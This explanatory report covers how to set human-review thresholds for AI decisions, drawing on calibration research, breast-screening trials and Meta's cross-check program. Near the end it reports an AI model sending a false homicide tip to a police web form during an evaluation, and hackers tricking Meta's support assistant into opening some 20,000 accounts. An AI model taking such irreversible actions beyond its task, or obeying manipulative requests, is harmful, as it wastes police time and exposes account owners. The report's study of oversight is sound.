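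Two systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate and GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate. To raise accuracy to 76%, people had to check 29.6% of Sonnet's cases and 39.2% of GPT-5.4's, because GPT-5.4's confidence predicted its mistakes less well. These review rates assume that the human reviewers are right 90% of the time.

### Who makes the final decision

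The simplest way to settle a dispute is a third vote. When two reviewers disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third vote decides it, so the result is only as accurate as the third reviewer is on disputed cases. Even a good caseworker may be much less accurate on files that two colleagues disagreed about. A third AI model may also make the same mistake as one of the first two, since votes from similar models add little independent evidence.

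A senior caseworker needs about as long to read the file but has less time to spare. However, they can both decide the case and say how to treat the next stairlift request. A consensus meeting takes more staff time because several people have to know the file and discuss it. It can be worthwhile if one of them noticed a fact that the others missed.

German breast screening uses such meetings on a large scale. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with at least one head radiologist, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary discussion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 461,818 examinations led to 54,337 of these meetings. The radiologists recalled 19,330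 women for further tests and found 2,881 cancers.

Sometimes a person needs to review only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of conference papers into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and had AI models score all of them. Adding human judgments on three well-chosen aspects predicted a paper's average review score almost as well as adding them on all ten. The best aspects to choose were those that affected the overall score and whose human scores were hard to predict from the AI scores. Choosing the aspects where AI and human scores differed most worked substantially less well. If a model always scores clarity two points too high, for example, subtracting two points corrects the error without human review. However, Tan and colleagues used an AI model to extract the human judgments from existing reviews, which probably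 made the predictions look better than they would be in practice.

### Setting a confidence threshold

If the programme uses confidence as its trigger, it has to decide how much confidence is enough. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, adapted older statistical methods into a procedure for AI judges. For the grant programme, it would work like this:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among decisions that the system makes alone, α, and the acceptable risk of setting a threshold that breaks this limit, δ.
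2. Have people judge a random sample of cases, called the calibration set.
3. Start with a high confidence threshold. Count the cases at or above it, n, and the errors among them, k.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate of such cases.
5. If the bound is no higher than α, lower the threshold and repeat steps 3 and 4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

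The upper bound is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with so few errors:

upper bound = the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Suppose the programme sets α at 3% and δ at 10%, and uses its 300 randomly sampled ordinary cases, which contained 12 errors.

| Confidence at least | Cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Within 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
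| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0.0% | 2.3% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 180 | 1 | 0.6% | 2.1% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 230 | 3 | 1.3% | 2.9% | Yes |
| 0.80 | 270 | 6 | 2.2% | 3.9% | No |
| Any | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 5.9% | No |

The programme would set the threshold at 0.90. In the sample, 70 of the 300 cases fall below it, so caseworkers should expect to receive about 2,290 of the month's 9,800 ordinary cases. Reading them would take about 760 hours, a month's work for five full-time caseworkers.

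A threshold of 0.80 would escalate fewer than half as many cases, and its observed error rate of 2.2% is below the limit. But that rate is based on six errors in 270 cases. It could easily be low by chance, and the true rate might be well over 3%.

The programme can test several thresholds without making the test stricter each time, because it tests them in a fixed order, from highest to lowest. Suppose 0.80 is the first threshold in that order with a true error rate above 3%. The programme can choose 0.80 or a lower threshold only if 0.80 passes the test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. Even with no errors, the highest threshold can't pass unless at least 76 cases reach it.

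Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on AI judges that chose the better of two texts. The judges had to match the choice most people made, which isn't always the right one. They were overconfident, so the researchers showed a judge examples of one person's choices before it gave its own, then repeated this with examples from other people. They measured confidence by averaging the probabilities the judge gave to each answer. This roughly halved the average gap between GPT-4 Turbo's confidence and its accuracy on a set of chatbot answers.

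Jung and colleagues also tried cheap models first and passed a case to a stronger one only when the cheaper judge was unsure. On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the judges decided 55.7% of cases and left the rest undecided. They met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random divisions of the data into calibration and test cases, in line with the 90% or more that a δ of 10% should ensure. When the researchers instead set GPT-4 Turbo's threshold by the observed error rate, it decided 57.7% of cases but met the target only 47.5% of the time. On conversations with chatbots, with a target of 85%, the full procedure decided 63.2% of cases and met the target 91.0% of the time.

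The models were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which are now far behind the best available. The share of cases they could decide is therefore a poor guide to current models, but the method of setting the threshold doesn't depend on which model a programme uses. The better measure of confidence can also be expensive. On the chatbot conversations, the version that imitated five people cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case, while the simplest version cost about a third less than GPT-4.

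### More automation from more human judgments

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, extend the idea to systems that revise their own work. One AI model answers a question, and another scores the answer and suggests improvements, for up to ten rounds. The organisation must choose the score an answer needs and the number of attempts allowed. Three possible scores and ten limits give 30 rules, enough that an unsafe one could easily pass a test by luck. Cho and Sun therefore use a stricter test that keeps the chance of approving any unsafe rule below 10%. Of the rules that pass, they use the one that seems to automate the most cases. If none passes, people decide every case.

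A test of this method used 8,495 questions about company reports, with a limit of 5% errors among the answers released without human review. With 1,000 expert evaluations, the system released answers to an average of 2.50% of new questions without review, and with 5,000 this rose to 24.17%. In both cases, about 1.20% of the released answers were wrong.

The results were closer to all or nothing than to the steady improvement the averages suggest. Cho and Sun repeated the calibration 30 times at each size. With 1,000 evaluations, they approved a rule in only three repetitions, and people had to answer every question in the other 27. With 5,000, they approved the same rule in 29 repetitions. The rule allowed ten attempts, required the highest possible score and automated 25% of questions. The extra evaluations provided enough evidence to use a rule that was already safe, but didn't improve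 the system itself.

Gathering that evidence would take about 1,670 hours for 5,000 evaluations if each took twenty minutes, so it makes sense only if the organisation will use the rule for a long time. Cho and Sun avoided this work by using questions with known answers, which they checked and corrected. The number of evaluations needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit. In one of their simulations, a system five percentage points below the limit needed 600 evaluations to reach its automation target reliably, while a system one point below it needed 16,300.

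*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes CARE, a method that learns how the AI's answers differ from people's and applies the correction to similar cases, so that each human judgment can improve more than one answer. If a caseworker corrects one decision about a storage heater, for example, CARE would adjust its predictions for other storage heaters. It also recalculates the confidence threshold as it learns, because a threshold set for the old predictions may not suit the new ones.

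On tasks that included detecting hate speech and predicting collisions, CARE needed 25% to 81% fewer human judgments than the methods Zhang and colleagues compared it with. In videos of workplace hazards, with a 5% limit on errors, it sent 21.7% of cases to people, compared with 57.1% for a method with a fixed threshold and no learning. This limit applies to all decisions, including the escalated ones, which Zhang and colleagues assume people always get right. With 21.7% of cases escalated, up to 6.4% of the AI's own decisions could therefore be wrong without breaking the 5% limit. Jung and colleagues, and Cho and Sun, limit errors among the AI's own decisions, which is a stricter limit at the same percentage.

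### When the model or the caseload changes

These methods all assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases, which often stops being true. Suppose that when the grant programme sets its threshold, one in ten of the system's confident decisions is about a boiler. The system gets 6% of those wrong and 0.8% of the others, so its overall error rate is 1.3%. In a cold January, half of the confident decisions are about boilers, and the error rate rises to 3.4%, which is above the 3% limit even though the programme hasn't changed the system or the threshold.

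Jung and colleagues tested a milder change. They set thresholds using answers from some chatbots and applied them to answers from others. The judges still met their targets more than 90% of the time, though they decided slightly fewer cases. This is encouraging for a programme whose applicants start writing their letters with a different chatbot, but less relevant to a new kind of repair or a change in the law.

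A new model needs a new threshold, because 0.90 can mean quite different things from different models. Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only if the models stay the same after calibration. CARE allows its own predictions to change as it learns, but assumes that all the cases come from the same source. Chatrath and colleagues recommend running and testing a system again after any material change to the model, its tools or the kind of cases it receives. They choose a threshold on one half of the cases and test it on the other half, and they don't adjust it if it fails.

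Each site may need its own threshold. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a British study of mammograms, the developer used 10,000 cases from each of two screening centres to choose a threshold for that centre. The researchers then removed all of those women's records before selecting cases for the study, so the developer could not fit the threshold to the test cases.

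### Evidence from breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the software also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

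The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Some of these tumours are new, but others were visible on the mammogram and the readers missed them. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference is not statistically significant, but the trial aimed only to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it did. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, while 98.5% of healthy women in both groups got a clear result (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to the expert panel's position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

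The trial is strong evidence that a programme can use AI scores to decide where a second reader is most needed. It doesn't show that AI can replace the first reader, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images.

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, used AI to check radiologists' decisions. A radiologist first read the mammogram without help. If the radiologist saw no problem but the software rated the images highly suspicious, an alert marked the area of concern and prompted a second look. The software also labelled clearly normal-looking images as normal in the radiologists' worklist.

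Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw an alert in 2,233 cases, or 0.9%. They changed their reading in 1,077 of these. After the consensus meetings, 541 of the women were recalled for tests, and 204 had cancer, about 12% of all the cancers found in the group. The extra work was small, since radiologists typically spent 99 seconds on a case with an alert, compared with 30 seconds on one that the software had not labelled either way. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which a high enough AI score sent a case straight to a consensus meeting even when both radiologists had found nothing.

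Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls did not increase. But PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and it classed more of the AI group's images as normal. Before adjustment for this and for which radiologists read the images, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so much of the estimated benefit depends on the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment by comparing groups in which the software should have made no difference, and found almost no difference. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would.

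### Errors that nobody disputes

If a file wrongly records a boiler as working, the grant system and an AI reviewer with the same file can make the same mistake with high confidence every time they read it. None of the three triggers would then send the case to a further reviewer.

Repeated approval by another model does not protect against this. Cho and Sun tested a rule that released an answer once the checking model had scored it at least 0.95 out of 1 five times in a row. It released answers to 76.9% of questions, but 5.72% of those answers were wrong, above the 5% limit. When they required three scores of at least 0.90, the error rate was 8.17%. Only the rules that required three or five perfect scores in a row met the limit, and they released at most 1.3% of answers.

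Calibration deals with part of the problem, because the caseworkers who judge the calibration cases can find confident errors. In the grant programme's sample, they found three among the 230 cases above the threshold, which corresponds to about 98 wrong decisions a month that nobody will escalate. The calculation accounts for these, but it can't account for errors the caseworkers missed because they relied on the same files.

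A low average error rate can also hide a group of cases that the system always gets wrong. The programme's limit of 3% would allow about 225 errors among the roughly 7,500 ordinary decisions the system makes alone. If the system confidently rejected all ten of the month's reports of frayed cables, the error rate would rise by only 0.13 percentage points. CARE's guarantee also applies only to the average error rate, although in its collision test the rate stayed below the limit in all six types of traffic situation that Zhang and colleagues examined.

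Breast screening has a check on cases that nobody disputed, because a missed cancer often causes symptoms later. PRAIM's results count only cancers found at screening, so they don't include tumours that the software and the radiologists all missed. The software labelled 154,891 mammograms in the AI group as normal, but radiologists still found 20 cancers among these women, which would have been missed if they had trusted the software completely. MASAI could go further by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. By contrast, a family whose application is wrongly refused may give up without the programme ever learning of the mistake.

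The programme therefore needs to keep reviewing some undisputed cases at random. The simplest way is to draw the monthly 300 from all ordinary cases, whether or not anyone has escalated them. The system will have decided about 230 of these alone. If errors among those 230 rose from the usual three a month to six, that could easily be chance, since an average of three produces six or more about 8% of the time. If the programme found 18 errors over three months instead of nine, it should suspect a real change, because chance would produce 18 or more only about 0.5% of the time.

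### Why the overturn rate says little about other cases

Among the 70 sampled cases below the threshold, nine decisions were wrong. If caseworkers correct every error and make none of their own, the overturn rate for escalated cases will be about 13%. This rate is high because the trigger is meant to find errors. A manager who applied it to all 9,800 ordinary cases would expect 1,260 errors instead of 392. Similarly, radiologists in PRAIM changed their reading after 48% of the alerts they saw, but this doesn't mean that half of their other clear results were wrong.

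The overturn rate also depends on the threshold. In the same sample, it would be 20% with a threshold of 0.80, 13% with 0.90 and 9% with 0.95. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 would cut the overturn rate by more than half without changing the system's decisions, because caseworkers would also receive easier cases.

The overturn rate can also stay the same while the system gets worse. Suppose an update causes the system to reject 200 more valid applications a month, all with high confidence. None of them reaches a caseworker, so the rate stays at 13% while the number of wrong decisions rises by half.

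The programme can estimate the total number of errors by treating the escalated cases as a separate stratum. This gives about 294 errors among the escalated cases and 98 among the rest, for a total of 392, which matches the number expected from the full sample.

How cases are chosen for review also matters when the programme uses caseworkers' corrections to improve the system. Escalated cases are unusually difficult, so a system that learns only from them gets no feedback on its confident mistakes. CARE reduces this problem by choosing some cases for human review separately from the confidence check and recording each case's probability of being chosen. Between periodic full recalculations, it learns only from these cases, using the recorded probabilities to correct for the selection. Humans decide the other escalated cases immediately, but CARE doesn't learn from them until the next full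 recalculation.

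## Deciding which cases are too important to leave to the system

If the grant system is confidently wrong and the AI reviewer makes the same mistake, the case won't be flagged to a caseworker. That is acceptable for a leaking gutter, but not for a family with no heating in January. The programme therefore also needs a rule that sends cases to a caseworker based on how much harm a wrong decision would do, whatever the system's confidence.

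### What makes a case important

The harm depends on how badly a wrong decision hurts each person, how many people it affects, how long it takes someone to correct it, and whether a correction can undo the damage. A simple formula combines these:

loss = people affected × (harm per day × days before correction + harm that a correction can't undo)

Suppose the system wrongly refuses a boiler to a household of four. If the programme values a day without heating at $30 a person and an appeal takes 20 days, the loss is 4 × $30 × 20, or $2,400. If appeals took five days, it would be $600. Faster appeals therefore make many cases less important, at least for people who do appeal, but they don't help when the harm can't be undone, as when a family's house has burnt down.

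A possible harm counts in proportion to its probability. If refusing to replace a frayed cable carries a 1 in 200 chance of a fire that does $200,000 of damage, the expected loss is $1,000. That figure leaves out the chance that the fire kills someone. Managers who don't want to put a price on a death can require a review of any case where someone could die, regardless of the formula's result.

### When a review is worth its cost

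Let p be the probability that the system's decision is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the reviewer's catch rate, or the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer notices and corrects. On average, a review then prevents a loss of p × L × c. If the review costs k, it is worth doing when

p × L × c > k, or equivalently L > k / (p × c)

The system gets 4% of ordinary cases wrong. If caseworkers catch 70% of those errors and a review costs $40, the threshold for review is an error that would cost $40 / (0.04 × 0.7), or about $1,430. A review of the boiler case would save $67 on average if appeals take 20 days, and $17 if they take five.

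The threshold depends heavily on the catch rate, which the programme has to measure. If the catch rate were 50%, the threshold would be $2,000. Reviewers can also change decisions that were right. If they do this to 1% of the correct decisions they review, and each of these mistakes costs as much as one by the system, the threshold rises from $1,430 to about $2,170.

The rule also assumes there are enough caseworkers. If 2,000 cases a month pass the threshold and the staff have time for 500, they should start with the cases where a review would prevent the most loss. Putting all 2,000 in one queue would make every applicant wait longer, which adds to the loss.

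### Reviewing everything above a set value

The error probability is usually the hardest number to estimate, and the threshold is very sensitive to it.

| Estimated probability of an error | Loss above which a $40 review is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | $11,430 |
| 1% | $5,710 |
| 4% | $1,430 |
| 10% | $570 |
| 100% | $57 |

Using the system's own confidence as the estimate can go badly wrong. Some of the models that Chatrath and colleagues tested on hospital records reported 100% confidence in most of their answers. Taken literally, that means an error probability of zero, so no loss would be large enough to justify a review.

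An average error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one type of case. At the average rate of 4%, reviewing a report of a frayed cable would save $28, less than the $40 the review costs, so the rule leaves it to the system. But if the system mishandles all ten of the month's cable reports, each review would save $700, and the programme would lose $7,000 by skipping $400 worth of reviews.

A fixed rule avoids the problem by ignoring the error probability. Financial auditors commonly examine every item above a set value and sample the rest. One of their sampling methods does this automatically. To make 100 selections from an account worth $10 million, auditors pick one dollar in every 100,000 and examine whichever item contains it. An item of $100,000 or more always contains at least one of those dollars, so they always examine it, while a $1,000 item has a 1% chance of being selected.

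The grant programme can choose its own limit by asking how low the error rate could plausibly be. If nobody believes that the system errs in fewer than 0.5% of any kind of case, a review is worthwhile whenever an error would lose more than $11,430. Below that limit, the programme can use its imperfect estimates.

The drawback is that caseworkers will read many files that the system got right. Reviewing all 200 large cases costs $8,000 a month and turns up ten errors, so each correction costs $800. That seems a fair price when the grants are large. A fixed limit also lets an outsider easily check that every case above it was reviewed. But people can learn to stay below it, for example by splitting one roof repair into two applications, so smaller cases still need random checks.

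### How Meta chooses posts for extra review

Cross-check, Meta's extra-review program, combines a fixed rule with an estimate of expected loss. It reviews posts that software or a person has already judged to break Meta's rules, to prevent wrongful removals. It doesn't look for harmful posts that the first check missed.

The fixed rule selects cases using a list of users and entities, such as pages and groups. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* reports that the list had about 660,000 entries in October 2021, including politicians, news publishers, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. Most employees could add names until September 2020, when Meta restricted this to a designated group.

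When someone on the list publishes a post that seems to break the rules, the post goes to a team that knows the region and language. If that team also finds a violation, a central team reviews the post and can make exceptions, for example because it is newsworthy. The post may then go to specialists in policy, law and communications and, in rare cases, to senior executives. According to the Oversight Board, a post can go through five reviews, including the original one, before Meta removes it. If any reviewer finds no violation, the process ends and the post stays up.

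This procedure protects harmless posts well, but it gives harmful ones several chances to stay up. Suppose each reviewer wrongly clears 10% of posts that break the rules. If their mistakes are independent, 19% of such posts would stay up after two further reviews and 34% after four.

In 2021, Meta added a content-based route open to posts by any user, now called General Secondary Review. Software called the cross-check ranker scores each post on five factors, most of which correspond to parts of the expected-loss rule.

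| Factor | What it measures | Counterpart in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Topic sensitivity | How sensitive or topical the subject is | Loss |
| Enforcement severity | How severe the penalty would be | Loss |
| False-positive probability | How likely it is that the post breaks no rule | Error probability |
| Predicted reach | How many people will probably see the post | Loss |
| Entity sensitivity | Who published it, based largely on the lists | Depends on why they are listed |

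Most cross-check reviews now come from this route. But Meta guaranteed a review only to people on the list, so the regional teams had to review those people's posts first and used whatever time was left for other posts. When Meta described the two routes, they together covered several thousand cases a day, a tiny share of its enforcement attempts.

A separate system, Dynamic Multi Review, sends cases that someone has already reviewed to more reviewers until a majority agrees. Meta requires more reviews if a post is spreading fast, has had many views or could contribute to serious harm, such as sexual exploitation. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority of five 99.1%. The gain is smaller if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, but it still makes sense to use the extra reviews on cases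 where an error would do the most damage.

### What the Oversight Board found

The Oversight Board concluded in 2022 that the list served Meta's business interests more directly than the human rights aims the company emphasised. One way onto it was to spend or generate a certain amount of money on Meta's platforms. When choosing whom to list, Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it mistakenly removed a post. It had no comprehensive way to identify the journalists and human rights defenders in a country who most needed protection. The United States and Canada accounted for 42% of the posts reviewed through the list but only 9% of Facebook's monthly users.

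The reviews were also slow. A decision on a listed user's post took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for users in the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. The posts stayed fully visible in the meantime, even though Meta told the Board that a post gets most of its views when it is new. The press reported that a football star had published intimate images of another person without consent. The video stayed online for more than a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog, and got 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram.

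Meta judged the program mainly by its overturn rate, which for listed users ranged from 30% to 90% depending on the period. The Board saw no evidence that the company tracked whether the final decisions were correct. If a reviewer clears a celebrity's harmful post to avoid trouble, the overturn rate rises and the program appears more effective. To rule this out, Meta would have needed a second review of a sample of the final decisions by people who didn't know who had published the posts.

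### Meta's defence and the changes it made

Meta's main argument is that some wrongful removals do unusual damage. If it wrongly deletes a reporter's video from a war zone or closes a group with a million members, the error affects many people besides the author. That is a sound reason to weigh reach and subject matter. Meta also maintains that reviewers apply the same rules to everyone and that extra review only makes enforcement more accurate. This is harder to accept, because only a small share of posts ever reached the people who could make exceptions, and listed users' posts were guaranteed to reach them before removal.

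The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta committed to implementing 11 fully and 15 in part, promised to study one, and rejected five. It agreed to clear the backlog, to review most of the list every year, and to separate business reasons for listing someone from human rights reasons where it could. It refused to label listed accounts publicly because this might make them targets. It also refused to publish how many people had seen harmful posts during the delays, which would have let outsiders see the harm the program causes.

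Meta also declined to let past overturn rates influence how it treats a post awaiting review, arguing that this could create a presumption of guilt. The worry is reasonable if the rates cover a whole region or language. But Meta's cross-check ranker already uses an estimate of how likely the first decision is to be wrong, so Meta has accepted the principle of taking likely errors into account.

### The move to AI review

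Since 2025, AI models have taken over much of the work that Meta's human reviewers did. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, they have taken over roughly half of the requests for human moderation, and Meta plans to raise this above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, gives the same figures but applies the 90% target to all review.

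Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would take the lead only where it had consistently outperformed existing methods in every test. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, its models caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. According to The Decoder, in Meta's later tests across its content policies, AI made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more real violations.

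These figures count every error equally, so they can't show whether the most harmful errors have become less common. Suppose people make 100 errors, two of them in high-impact cases where a mistake does 50 times the usual harm. AI models make 87 errors, 13% fewer, but four are in high-impact cases. If an ordinary error does one unit of harm, the total rises from 198 units to 283, or 43%. Nothing suggests that this has happened at Meta, but the company would need to publish error rates by level of impact to rule it out.

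Some of Meta's staff doubt that its AI moderation is ready. One told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there isn't enough oversight for such a fast rollout. Meta denies that cost is the motive, though the change should save it billions of dollars a year. The Board's co-chairs were more hopeful. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages. They also warned that AI systems struggle with sarcasm and coded language and may fail to keep up with a sudden crisis, and they asked Meta to publish its test results.

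People at Meta still handle decisions that the company recognises as high-impact, such as informing the police when the law requires it. But some important decisions may look routine until something goes wrong. Hutchinson describes how hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. Helping someone back into their account is ordinary customer service, but if the person doesn't own the account, it gives a stranger access to all of the owner's private messages.

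### What should happen while a case waits

While a case waits for review, the organisation can carry out the system's decision, hold it back or do something in between. Suppose p is the probability that a decision to remove a post is wrong. Leaving the post up until the review does less expected harm than removing it if

p × harm of removing a harmless post > (1 − p) × harm of leaving up a harmful one

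Overturn rates are a rough estimate of p if the reviewers are usually right. In 2022, reviewers overturned 70% to 80% of the content-based cases they examined. Leaving those posts up made sense unless a harmful post did more than about 2.3 to 4 times as much damage as a wrongful removal. When the overturn rate for listed users fell to its lowest, 30%, leaving posts up made sense only if wrongful removals did more than about 2.3 times as much damage as harmful posts. But an intimate image published without consent can do so much harm that Meta should hide it even if the first decision is probably wrong.

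Meta now makes some such distinctions. It told the Board that it already removed some extremely severe content before the extra review and made some other posts less visible. The Board also suggested covering a post with a notice that a review is pending, which limits the harm and is easy to reverse.

The grant programme has similar options. If a boiler application needs a caseworker's decision, the programme can lend the family electric heaters that afternoon. For a failing roof beam it can pay for temporary props, and for a frayed cable it can send an electrician to disconnect the circuit. These measures cost little compared with a full repair, and they make the caseworker's decision less urgent. If the programme only puts the application on hold, the family goes without help during that time, just as if it had been refused.

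Every hold also needs a time limit and a default outcome if nobody reviews the case in time. At Meta, if nobody reviewed a content-based case within two to four days, it dropped out of the queue and the company carried out the original decision. The Board pointed out that, given the high overturn rates, many of those removals were probably mistakes. However, the ranker put the strongest candidates for review first, so the unreviewed cases may have contained fewer mistakes than the reviewed ones. Cases involving listed users had no time limit, so a post could wait 222 days.

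### Who decides what counts as important

The people who decide which cases are important also decide whose mistakes get corrected. The Board wanted the people who choose accounts for protection to be independent of those who manage Meta's relations with governments and customers. Meta replied that its operations staff already report separately from its public policy staff. It added that, as a business, it will inevitably take economic considerations into account. In fact, its legal and partnerships teams assessed eligibility for three of the six categories on the list.

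The grant programme has conflicts of interest too. The company that supplies the AI system would like a high automation rate, and caseworkers might prefer a shorter queue. Neither should set the threshold alone. The managers responsible for the programme should approve it, and tenants' groups and electricians should be able to propose kinds of repair that always go to a person. The Board similarly proposed that civil society organisations nominate people for Meta's list, and Meta accepted the proposal in part.

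Letting the AI system rate the importance of its own cases would also be risky. If it treats a frayed cable as just a $60 repair, it may reject the application and rate it as unimportant for the same reason. A rule based on simple facts, such as whether the repair involves gas or electricity or whether a baby lives in the home, is cruder but avoids that mistake.

Meta has refused to publish its detailed criteria because people could exploit them. Grant applicants who knew the criteria might likewise learn to mention sparks in every letter. But the programme can be fairly open about its criteria and tolerate some exaggeration, because an unnecessary review costs $40, while someone can lose their home if a cable is missed.

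Legislators sometimes decide which cases a system may not settle alone. The European Union's AI Act requires at least two people to separately verify and confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. These systems recognise people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. Each verifier must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The second check adds less protection if both people tend to mistake the same lookalikes for a match.

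The rule doesn't depend on how confident the system is, which is sensible when a false match could lead to an arrest. But the requirement for two people doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do particularly serious harm in these areas. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it until 2 December 2027.

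### A false tip to the police

All these rules require someone to recognise beforehand that a kind of decision could be important. In July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model used its form to send a message falsely suggesting that it might have information about a case.

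Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. Most web forms are harmless, and a rule based on money would also have allowed this one. But the model could not retract the tip after sending it, and a false tip in a murder case can waste detectives' time or raise a family's hopes.

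The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. So a spam filter that Anthropic did not control had limited the damage. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable", and it would have made the damage much worse if the tip had reached a detective.

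The company and the police also described the seriousness of such events differently. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other incidents as having had "minimal real-world impact". The police stressed in their statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Both descriptions are fair, since the company was describing what happened and the police what could have happened. The possible harm matters more when deciding which actions need approval in advance, because nobody knows then whether a spam filter will catch the mistake.

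Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a sensible temporary measure, but it would be impractical for an AI agent that fills in web forms. Such an agent could instead draft any message to the police, a court, a hospital or an emergency service and wait for a person to approve it before sending. At $40 a review, checking every web form would be expensive, but few ordinary tasks involve messages to these services.

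## Whether human reviewers catch the errors sent to them

Sending a case to a caseworker improves the decision only if the caseworker notices the error and corrects it. To do that, the caseworker needs evidence that reveals the error, time to read it, the skill to understand it, the authority to overrule the system and a reason to try. If each of these were present in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would be present in only 59%.

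*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list and also requires that people can control their own attention. Even someone with good intentions can't effectively oversee a fleet of self-driving vehicles if the task is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

Reviewers can easily overlook missing evidence. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that a lawyer checking an AI-written draft can look up a suspicious citation, but nothing in the draft points to a relevant ruling that the AI left out. The lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. A caseworker who sees only the system's summary of an application has the same problem if the summary omits a baby in the household. Reviewers may also lack the authority to have errors corrected. The judges at the Board of Veterans' Appeals could ignore the reviewers' memos,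 and Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection without stopping the rejected action.

### Accepting the system's answer too readily

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated result and discount evidence against it. A caseworker who upholds a wrong refusal because the system recommended it makes an error of commission. An inspector who overlooks a frayed cable because the system didn't flag it makes an error of omission.

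In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. Since only half the cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

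Experienced reviewers catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

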